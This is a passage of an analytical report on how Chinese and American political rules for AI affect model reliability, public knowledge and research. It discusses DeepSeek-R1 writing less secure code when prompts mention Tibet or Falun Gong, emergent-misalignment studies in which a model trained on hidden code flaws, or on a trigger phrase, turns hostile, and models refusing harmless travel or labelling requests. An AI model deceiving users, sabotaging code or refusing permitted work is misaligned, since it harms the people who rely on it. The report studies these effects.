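If the facts survive post-training, later developers can recover much of what it suppressed. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China, although the original lean sometimes returns. People who use the original model still see only its answers. If the facts survive, the developer may also have trained the model to contradict what it learned earlier, which is close to training it to be dishonest. This raises the question of whether the dishonesty stays within the censored subjects.

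### Answers about other countries

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from questions about politics outside China. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries. Some Chinese models often recited China's official positions instead of discussing the country, and occasionally didn't mention the country. These answers are useless even to readers who agree with China's positions, because they don't address the question.

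Qwen3 may have instructions that produce a milder version of this. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), researchers at the China Media Project got the model to describe its guidelines on countries' reputations. The guidelines it described called for positive answers about China, with no negative statements, and neutral answers about other countries. For Kenya and Belgium, they also included avoiding political or sensitive topics. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of their answers.

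Restrictions can also affect requests with no obvious political content. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong was the cause. Ozerov found that some models doing routine work used official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. One was OpenAI's latest image model, so China's rules can't be the only cause. A user who asked for a map or a travel guide might not notice the wording before publishing it.

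### The DeepSeek coding test

The best-known claim of spillover into an unrelated task comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, websites and encryption. It added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

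Without any added phrase, 19 percent of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

Each combination's result comes from only 250 programs. For the Tibetan control system, 27.2 percent is 68 programs, while 19 percent would be about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs and each result is independent, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The gap would be fairly good evidence if it came from a single comparison chosen in advance, but at that rate chance alone would produce three or four gaps of this size among the 120 combinations compared with the baseline.

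CrowdStrike says that the effects of several phrases were statistically significant, but does not describe its test or say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons. The phrases that made the code less secure do form a pattern, as they included Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. These names are unlikely to have stood out by chance, since the list was made up largely of companies and ordinary institutions. The exact size of the effect is less credible, because CrowdStrike puts the increase at "up to" 50 percent, and the largest of many noisy results usually exaggerates the true effect.

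Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives figures from an earlier report on CrowdStrike's tests, in which 22.8 percent of the code for an industrial control system had flaws when Tibet wasn't mentioned. If the two sets of figures are comparable, placing the system in Tibet added only 4.4 points, and the rest of the increase came from mentioning an industrial control system.

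In the earlier figures, the effect is larger for the Islamic State, at 42.1 percent. Most developers, in China or elsewhere, train their models not to help terrorists. Part of the effect may therefore come from ordinary safety training, or from negative descriptions of a group in the training text, rather than from a Chinese rule on viewpoint.

CrowdStrike used another language model to judge whether the code was secure. A human expert checked 85 of the programs and found the judge 91 percent accurate. Random mistakes would normally hide part of a real difference rather than create a false one. If the judge was equally accurate on secure and insecure code, the measured difference would be 82 percent of the true one, so the observed 8.2 points would correspond to a true difference of 10 points. It would be more serious if the judge was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike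 doesn't say whether it removed those words before grading.

The company also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about insecure AI code. This makes independent confirmation more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### An attempt to repeat the coding result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz, a user of the forum LessWrong, describes four attempts with a colleague to make the model write more vulnerable code by adding politically sensitive phrases to prompts. None produced a noticeable difference between prompts with and without the phrases.

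The first attempt followed CrowdStrike's method, with 20 tasks tried five times each. This produced 100 programs for each phrase, which is too few to be decisive. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 28 percent of the time. The judge also rated about 85 percent of the programs as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, so the phrases could not have raised that rate much. The second attempt asked the judge simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.

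The other two attempts are more informative. One used 282 examples from an established set of security tests and checked the code with software that looks for known flaws, so an AI judge's bias about Tibet could not affect the grades. If each phrase was tried on all 282 examples, the experiment had roughly a 64 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. The second tested DeepSeek on ordinary programming problems, which it solved normally even when the prompt was openly hostile to the Communist Party.

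As gersonkroiz acknowledges, CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment, and the pair had no background in security. Their results give reason to doubt the size of the effect but don't rule out a smaller one. Casademunt and colleagues found that a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 told far fewer political falsehoods than the original. If political training damaged the code, as CrowdStrike suggests, one would expect the model that retained less of that training to write better code for Tibet. But CrowdStrike reports that the smaller model often showed even stronger biases in its code than the original.

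### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek's model may write insecure code because of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

Betley and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a security class didn't show the wider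 bad behaviour. The first model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent deception as well as from the faulty code.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions, but only when the phrase was present. This is the closest parallel to CrowdStrike's result, because DeepSeek-R1 also usually wrote good code and wrote worse code when certain words appeared.

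*LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu et al., 2025) found that mixing just 1 percent of bad examples into ordinary training data reduced honest behaviour by more than 20 percent. A developer that tested only a model's ability might not notice a loss of honesty. Political examples probably also make up a small share of a Chinese model's post-training, so this finding makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible.

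But CrowdStrike's explanation has a gap, because it assumes that political training can lead to bad code, whereas Betley and colleagues trained models on bad code and got bad answers about other subjects. Political examples may not affect a model in the same way. An evasive answer about Tibet is much less obviously malicious than a hidden security flaw, although a confident falsehood may be closer to one. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

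The results could also have causes other than emergent misalignment. Tom's Hardware mentions that a model may have learned from far more code written for American customers than for Tibetan ones, and the most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests was for American customers. DeepSeek-R1 also declined to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program. The training behind these refusals might also make it write worse code when it doesn't refuse outright.

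An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving two copies of one model the same post-training, except that only one copy was trained to follow the political restrictions. If only that copy wrote worse code for Tibet, the restrictions would be the cause. If both did, the cause would have to be something else, such as the training text.

### Mathematics, code and general ability

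Chinese developers have built very capable models despite political restrictions. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, across mathematics, natural science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. The model was about eight months behind the leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which regards Chinese models as a security risk, lists their near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies adopt them.

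The gap is larger on some tasks. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested a newer Chinese model on 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which gives the attacker control of the target, while the strongest models managed it for 20 flaws on average. The evaluation did not test political answers, so it provides no evidence that censorship caused the difference.

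Chinese models have more obvious reasons to be behind than political rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that they may fall as much as nine months behind and blames American export controls, less mature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A developer with fewer good chips would probably trail even without political rules. Comparing countries therefore can't show whether censorship slightly weakens models, but the Chinese models' near-frontier scores make a very large loss of general ability unlikely.

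A better comparison is between a model and a version of it with the censorship removed. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity, which was testing its own product, reported that the new version did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. This is some evidence that the restrictions had not reduced the model's general ability, but the retraining might have left earlier damage in place, or caused a small loss that cancelled out a gain.

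Ordinary tests of ability would miss the kind of damage CrowdStrike describes, because test questions such as mathematics problems rarely mention Tibet. Suppose that one coding request in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises the probability of vulnerable code by 8.2 percentage points. The overall rate of vulnerable code would rise by only 0.0082 points, too little for a standard test to detect, but the person who sent that request would face the full increase in risk. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. A company that wants to use a Chinese model should therefore test it with the names, places and languages its work involves.

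### The American neutrality rule

No published study appears to have isolated the American neutrality rule's effect on reliability. The rule is recent, and the GSA clause took effect only in October. Vendors may have complied just by handing over documents, in which case their models' answers would not have changed.

The Chinese results can't show how the American order affects reliability, because Chinese developers have to keep whole subjects out of their models' answers, whereas the American order calls for truthful answers and allows partisan ones on request. The American order could in principle improve reliability if it made developers check for errors like those in Gemini's historical pictures. But a developer worried about losing a contract could train its model to hedge on well-established facts that sound political, which would make the model less useful and no more neutral.

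Researchers could test for both effects by comparing the version of a model that a vendor sells to the government with the version it sells to private customers, ideally where only the system prompt differs. If the vendor sells everyone the same version, researchers would have to compare it with an older one and would have trouble separating the effect of the rule from the effects of the developer's other changes.

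## What the rules do to public knowledge

No published experiment appears to have given some people a politically restricted chatbot and others an unrestricted one, then tested what each group knew months later. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from studies of schoolbooks and internet censorship. Experiments with slanted chatbots are more direct, but most measured opinions only minutes after people had read the AI's text or talked to it.

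### China's new politics textbooks

Nearly all of China's provinces introduced a new high school politics course, in different years between 2004 and 2010. The government openly intended the course to shape students' beliefs. Students who entered high school in the year it was introduced took it for all three years, while students one year ahead of them took only the old course.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. They compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that had switched courses with the same year groups in provinces that had not. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between provinces and of nationwide changes in opinion.

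The new course moved several opinions in the direction the government wanted. Students who had taken it trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. The share who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher than among students of the old course. The course failed to move other opinions as intended. It had no significant effect on national identity, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if at all.

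Sixty-five percent of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower, which suggests that many were willing to be critical rather than give the answers they thought the government wanted. A more serious limitation than possible insincerity is that only 18.6 percent of the students invited took part, all of them at one elite university.

These students could read other views online and knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught, yet the course still influenced them. People who know that a chatbot has to follow Beijing's rules may therefore be influenced by it too. However, a school has much more power over its students than a chatbot has over its users, because students spend three years on the course and need it for the university entrance exam. The study also measured attitudes more than knowledge, and trusting officials more is not in itself a mistake.

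### Evolution in American schools

Evolution is a better test of knowledge because it is well-established science. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 American states expanded the coverage of evolution in their science standards, which set out what public schools should teach, and 15 reduced it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) compared neighbouring year groups before and after these changes, using national data on students' test answers and adults' beliefs and jobs.

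Students answered more questions about evolution correctly at the end of high school if their state covered it more fully. Arold reports in Education Next (2022) that comprehensive coverage, compared with none, made people 33 percentage points more likely to accept evolution as adults. It also made them 0.04 percentage points more likely to work in the life sciences, a relative increase of 23 percent because so few people have such jobs.

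Arold also expresses the effect on belief as a *persuasion rate* of 79 percent, meaning that 79 percent of the people who would not otherwise have accepted evolution changed their minds. If about 58 percent would have accepted it anyway, 42 percent were left to persuade, and the 33-point increase is about 79 percent of 42. The effect is remarkably large, but it compares the two extremes of coverage, and most reforms were smaller.

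Several checks support the result. The reforms did not affect students' knowledge of other science, or adults' religious and political attitudes. They also did not affect knowledge of evolution among private school students, whose schools don't have to follow the standards. If the states had simply been turning more secular or more interested in science, some of this knowledge or these attitudes should have changed too.

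Americans who learned nothing about evolution at school could have read about it in a library or online, but many evidently never caught up. This is the best evidence that leaving a subject out of one trusted source can affect what people know, even in a free country. But science standards also influence textbooks and lesson plans, so they affect a student far more than a few incomplete chatbot answers would.

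### Uncensored internet access in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep using the censored internet or to receive 18 months of free access to tools that bypass the censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with tools to visit Western news sites.

Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news, but inexpensive encouragement did. Chen and Yang paid students $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the encouragement ended, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only free access. By the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

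Reading the news taught students more about current events and made them more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan to leave. Chen and Yang found that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes. Students passed on only a little of what they learned, so a few well-informed people may not do much to correct everyone else.

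The experiment suggests that a chatbot could matter most by telling people there is something to look for. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in a summary by the American Economic Association. A chatbot that mentioned a censored event in passing might have some of the effect of Chen and Yang's quizzes. One that gives only the official account provides no such clue, even to people who already have the tools to bypass censorship.

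### State media in models that no mandate binds

China's AI rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but its control of newspapers can also influence models built in California. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced this influence in six studies.

The researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated. One contained about 531,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They then searched for long passages from these collections in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public set of training text taken from the web.

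More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's text from pages that had copied it.

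CulturaX is public, but companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret. So in the second study, Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included the state's text.

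The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and further pre-trained copies of it on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's, compared with the 50 percent expected if the training had no effect. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, while the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered that it was.

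This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, though it may exaggerate the effect on commercial models. Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last, and text seen late in training tends to influence models more. A commercial developer would mix these articles with trillions of other words.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers after translation, without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, they judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Larger and newer models showed the same pattern when an AI judge compared the answers.

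The fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had asked online. Waight and colleagues also sampled Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT and found that half were for text such as school essays and work documents. Any slant in that text could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. Four commercial models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

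The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, since people in countries without a free press might write more warmly about their governments for other reasons. But the models did not show this pattern when asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply produce more positive answers about every government. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the six studies, including this one, with newer models and found similar results.

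The four studies that compared models' answers measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. An answer in Chinese could be more favourable to Beijing than one in English because the English answer was too harsh. The results also show the effect of China's control of the press rather than its regulation of AI, since foreign models would have been trained on text from that press even if China had never issued the Interim Measures.

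State text gets into AI models for practical reasons. Governments publish a lot of it for free and repeat the same phrases, which models learn easily, while censors remove text that contradicts it. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies for using their work. A developer that collects whatever is free will therefore collect a lot of official text, even if no government tells it to.

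China's AI rules may strengthen the effect in Chinese models. Suppose 20 of every 100 documents about a political leader repeat state text, and a company's filter removes 40 of the other 80 because they contain forbidden content. The share of documents that repeat state text then rises from 20 percent to 33 percent (20 of the remaining 60), even though the company has added none.

### How much state media the training data contains

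*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) released a much wider collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, taken from FineWeb, another public set of training text. The paper defines state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so the collection includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT. It separates outlets with editorial independence from those that the state controls.

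In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of the total. The last part of the increase came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages for training. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 percent.

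The problem is much larger in languages with little text online:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

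A company that wants its model to speak Uyghur can't easily do without state media, because it has few other sources. Li and colleagues found that pages on state media's own websites make up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in this collection. That is compatible with the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, because they also counted copies on other sites.

State media can also influence a model through retrieval, after its training has ended. Li and colleagues asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and let them consult either Wikipedia or state media before answering. Consulting Wikipedia moved the answers closer to Wikipedia's account in 7 of 8 tests. Consulting state media moved them further from it in 8 of 16 tests and closer in only 2. When a model read one country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims, most of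 all if the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Mixing the claimants' media made the answers more consistent across languages, but no closer to Wikipedia's. The models were fairly old, and Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for who owns a disputed territory.

### Whether slanted answers change people's minds

A slant in a chatbot's answers harms public knowledge only if people believe those answers. Several recent experiments show that chatbots can persuade people. In a study in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in earlier tests. The effects were larger in Canada and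 Poland. The models tested included DeepSeek and GPT-4o, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

Chatbots persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the number of factual claims in each conversation with the change in people's opinions. According to LSE's summary, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive ones also tended to be the least accurate. A long, detailed official account may therefore be more convincing than a slogan, even when its details are wrong.

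The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade people. State-aligned framing usually reaches people who only want information, and two other experiments are closer to that situation.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in its default style or with a liberal or conservative slant. All were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

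The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. If opinions follow a bell curve, the liberal summaries would move a typical reader from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. This is a small change, but it came from reading two short texts that contained no false statements.

GPT-4o's default summaries also moved opinions slightly to the left, to 3.57. This supports the premise of Trump's order that a developer's model can influence people who haven't asked it for a political opinion. The evidence is fairly weak, because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

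Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, assigned 299 Americans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be biased. The participants asked it their own questions about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81 percent of first questions asked what the subject was.

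Participants' opinions generally moved towards the model's bias, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. In a second task, they divided a city's budget, and Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Some biased models had no extra effect, particularly where the neutral model had already moved people in the same direction. The experiment was small and measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

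### Visible refusals and unseen framing

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54 percent of the people who used a biased model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. They had to choose between yes and no, so guessing would have produced about 50 percent. The people who noticed the bias seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, though the study was too small to be sure.

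Telling people that an AI wrote a text doesn't seem to help either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who knew that an AI wrote the message changed their views about as much as readers who thought a human wrote it.

A specific warning about political bias reduced persuasion more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive, so most of its influence remained.

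That warning also had a downside, because ChatGPT's answers were meant to correct misconceptions and it had instructions to be truthful. People who learn that a government controls a chatbot's political answers may similarly start to doubt its accurate answers about medicine or economics. A mandate could therefore harm public knowledge even among users who see through the official framing.

These experiments tested slanted arguments rather than omitted facts, which are probably harder to notice. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that casual users are unlikely to recognise Chinese talking points in an answer that seems balanced. This is plausible, but the study rated only the answers and did not test users.

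Whether people notice what an AI leaves out probably depends on what they already know. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek twice why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who documented the Covid outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both answers praised China's "independent judiciary" without mentioning her name. Anyone who asks about Zhang by name can see that the answer avoids the question, but someone who asks whether China's courts treat journalists fairly could get much the same answer and never learn that she exists.

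An open refusal at least shows people that something is missing. In tests of small models, Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 10.9 percent of answers and open refusals in 4.1 percent. No experiment appears to have compared what people believe after each kind of answer.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models now reach many people outside China, often through other companies' products. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American firms of all sizes were building on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that replacing these models later would take years, so a political restriction that a firm overlooks now could stay in its products for a long time.

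These firms' customers run a greater risk of getting political answers from a Chinese model when they use products that answer general questions or summarise the news, or when they do routine business research. People rarely ask a coding tool about Tiananmen Square, and a delivery company has little reason to let its chatbot discuss Taiwan. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked DeepSeek whether China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025. DeepSeek wrongly said yes. A shipping company that relied on this answer could make an expensive mistake even if it had no interest in politics.

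A model's political restrictions can also depend on how a company obtains it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The number of companies that use a Chinese model is therefore a poor measure of how many people encounter its political restrictions.

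The effect on knowledge may be greater in countries where people have fewer chatbots in their own language. A Ugandan who wants answers in a local language may have only a few to choose from, including the one built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, while an American who doubts a chatbot can easily try several others.

### Other sources and curiosity

Defenders of these rules can reply that people learn from newspapers, relatives, teachers and their own experience as well as from chatbots. A resident of a Chinese city can see whether local officials take bribes, whatever a chatbot says. The textbook reform had no significant effect on several of the attitudes the government wanted to change, even after three years of lessons.

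This reply is stronger for the American procurement rules than for China's, because China also censors the press and the internet. But Arold's results show that people can go years without learning a well-known scientific fact, even when other sources are easy to find.

Refusals might also make people curious. If a chatbot writes an answer and then deletes it, as DeepSeek and Yi-large have done, the user learns that the subject is forbidden and may look it up elsewhere. No experiment seems to have tested how often this happens. Chen and Yang's results offer some support, because a small push was enough to give students a lasting interest in foreign news. But Chen and Yang paid the students to visit a particular website. A user who gets a refusal has to work out where to find the answer, and in China may also need a tool to get past the censors.

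Even curious people have no reason to look further if they don't know that an answer is incomplete. China limits AI refusals of harmless questions, which gives people more answers but fewer signs of censorship. This probably helps someone who asks how the National People's Congress works, but someone who asks about a disputed part of Chinese history might learn more from a refusal.

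## What the rules do to research

Rules on what AI may express can slow the companies that develop models, distort the results of scholars who use them, and influence which research subjects get government support. A few studies show how a censored model can spoil a measurement. Hardly anyone has published figures on the cost to developers, and the American changes to research policy are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

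### The cost to developers

Chinese developers spend time on compliance they could otherwise spend improving their models. Besides building test banks and keyword lists, a company has to record where its training data came from. According to Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft standard, it must keep licences for open-source data, authorisations for users' data and contracts for purchased data. A separate draft on data labelling would have required at least 30 percent of labelling work to go towards avoiding the 31 listed risks instead of making the model more capable.

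The 2024 draft also required companies to repeat the whole security assessment after an "important" update, but did not clearly explain which updates count. A developer that improves its model every few weeks therefore has a reason to hold changes back or describe them as minor.

Alibaba's request for lighter control of training data gives some idea of which rules do the most harm. The company accepted limits to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets, but otherwise wanted regulators to leave "room for technological development". It had a commercial interest in looser rules, but it was willing to accept more restrictions on output in exchange, which suggests it thought filtering the data harmed its models more than restricting their output did.

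In *Communist AI?*, Davies summarises a related complaint that engineers made to the Financial Times. Most language models learn mainly from English text, which the engineers said made it harder to bring their training data into line with the rules. The company that passed the government's test after "guessing and adjusting" also lost time, but Davies doesn't say how much. Typical waiting times don't appear to be public, so the average delay to a Chinese release is unknown.

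Regulators also intervene after a company releases a model. Pan and Xu quote an official account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. The regulator didn't identify the sources, which could have been political, pirated or pornographic.

These rules have not stopped Chinese companies from building the best open-weight models in the world. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek is only about eight months behind the leading American developers. Approval is not rare. Pan and Xu report that 238 generative AI services completed the filing process in 2024.

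But the successful companies are a biased sample. A bank of 2,000 test questions costs a start-up about as much as it costs Alibaba, and a start-up that gave up would not appear in the count of approved services. Without the rules, DeepSeek might also be closer to the American companies. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that censorship prevents advanced AI research, but not to show that it does little harm to it.

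Some companies may gain from political control of the internet. Sun (2024), in *Damocles's Switchboard*, studied a sharp increase in China's blocking of foreign websites in 2014. Afterwards, Chinese firms that depend heavily on data earned 26 percent more revenue than other Chinese firms. Sun attributes this to users who lost foreign services and moved to domestic ones, which gave those services money and data. Chinese AI companies may have benefited in the same way since China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

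### What the research exemption leaves exposed

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the mainland public. A historian at a Chinese university can therefore train a model on an archive and use it for her own research without filing it with the regulator or testing it against the Core Socialist Values. The government wanted to encourage this kind of work. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final Measures contain three articles favouring innovation that the April 2023 draft lacked.

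The exemption becomes less certain when the historian shares her model. The Measures don't define the "public", and Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023) warns that a broad reading could make the exemption's limits unclear. Under Article 22, providing a service includes giving access through a programmable interface, which lets other people's software send requests to a model. If the historian opened such an interface so that anyone could check her results, she might have to comply with the rules on content and training data. The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights, so it is unclear whether that would count as providing a service. Scientists normally share their materials so that others can find their mistakes, and the exemption protects them least when they do.

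It also lifts only the Interim Measures. The Cybersecurity Law and China's other restrictions on publishing still apply to whatever the historian writes.

Most scholars can't afford to train a capable model. If they use a commercial chatbot, they get the version its developer adapted to the rules. Downloading a model's weights may not avoid the censorship. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to its weights. The exemption is therefore most useful to institutions with enough money and computing power to train or retrain models. No published case appears to show how officials have applied it to a university.

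### When the measuring instrument is censored

Social scientists now use language models for work they once gave to research assistants, such as labelling thousands of social media posts. If a model refuses to label a random subset of posts, the researcher loses data but the averages stay about right, whereas refusals mainly on one subject skew the averages.

Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify requests for help with political activity by how much each involved organising other people. The models did not have to help with the activity. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled every request. ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, almost always when the request was about organising people in China. It refused about 85 percent of those requests and none of the 24 matching requests without political content.

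Suppose a political scientist uses Doubao to label 1,000 posts from China and 1,000 from another country. In each group, 200 posts urge people to organise. If Doubao refuses 85 percent of the Chinese posts that do so and labels everything else correctly, the results are:

| Posts | Urge people to organise | Refused | Labelled | Share of labelled posts that urge people to organise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
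| China | 200 of 1,000 | 170 | 830 | 30 of 830, or 3.6% |
| Other country | 200 of 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |

The researcher would conclude that people in China call for collective action less than a fifth as often as people in the other country, although the true rates are the same.

The general rule is:

observed share = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Here *p* is the true share of posts that urge people to organise, *a* is the model's refusal rate for those posts, and *b* is its refusal rate for the others. If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the observed share equals *p*. The total number of refusals therefore matters much less than whether the refused posts differ from the rest.

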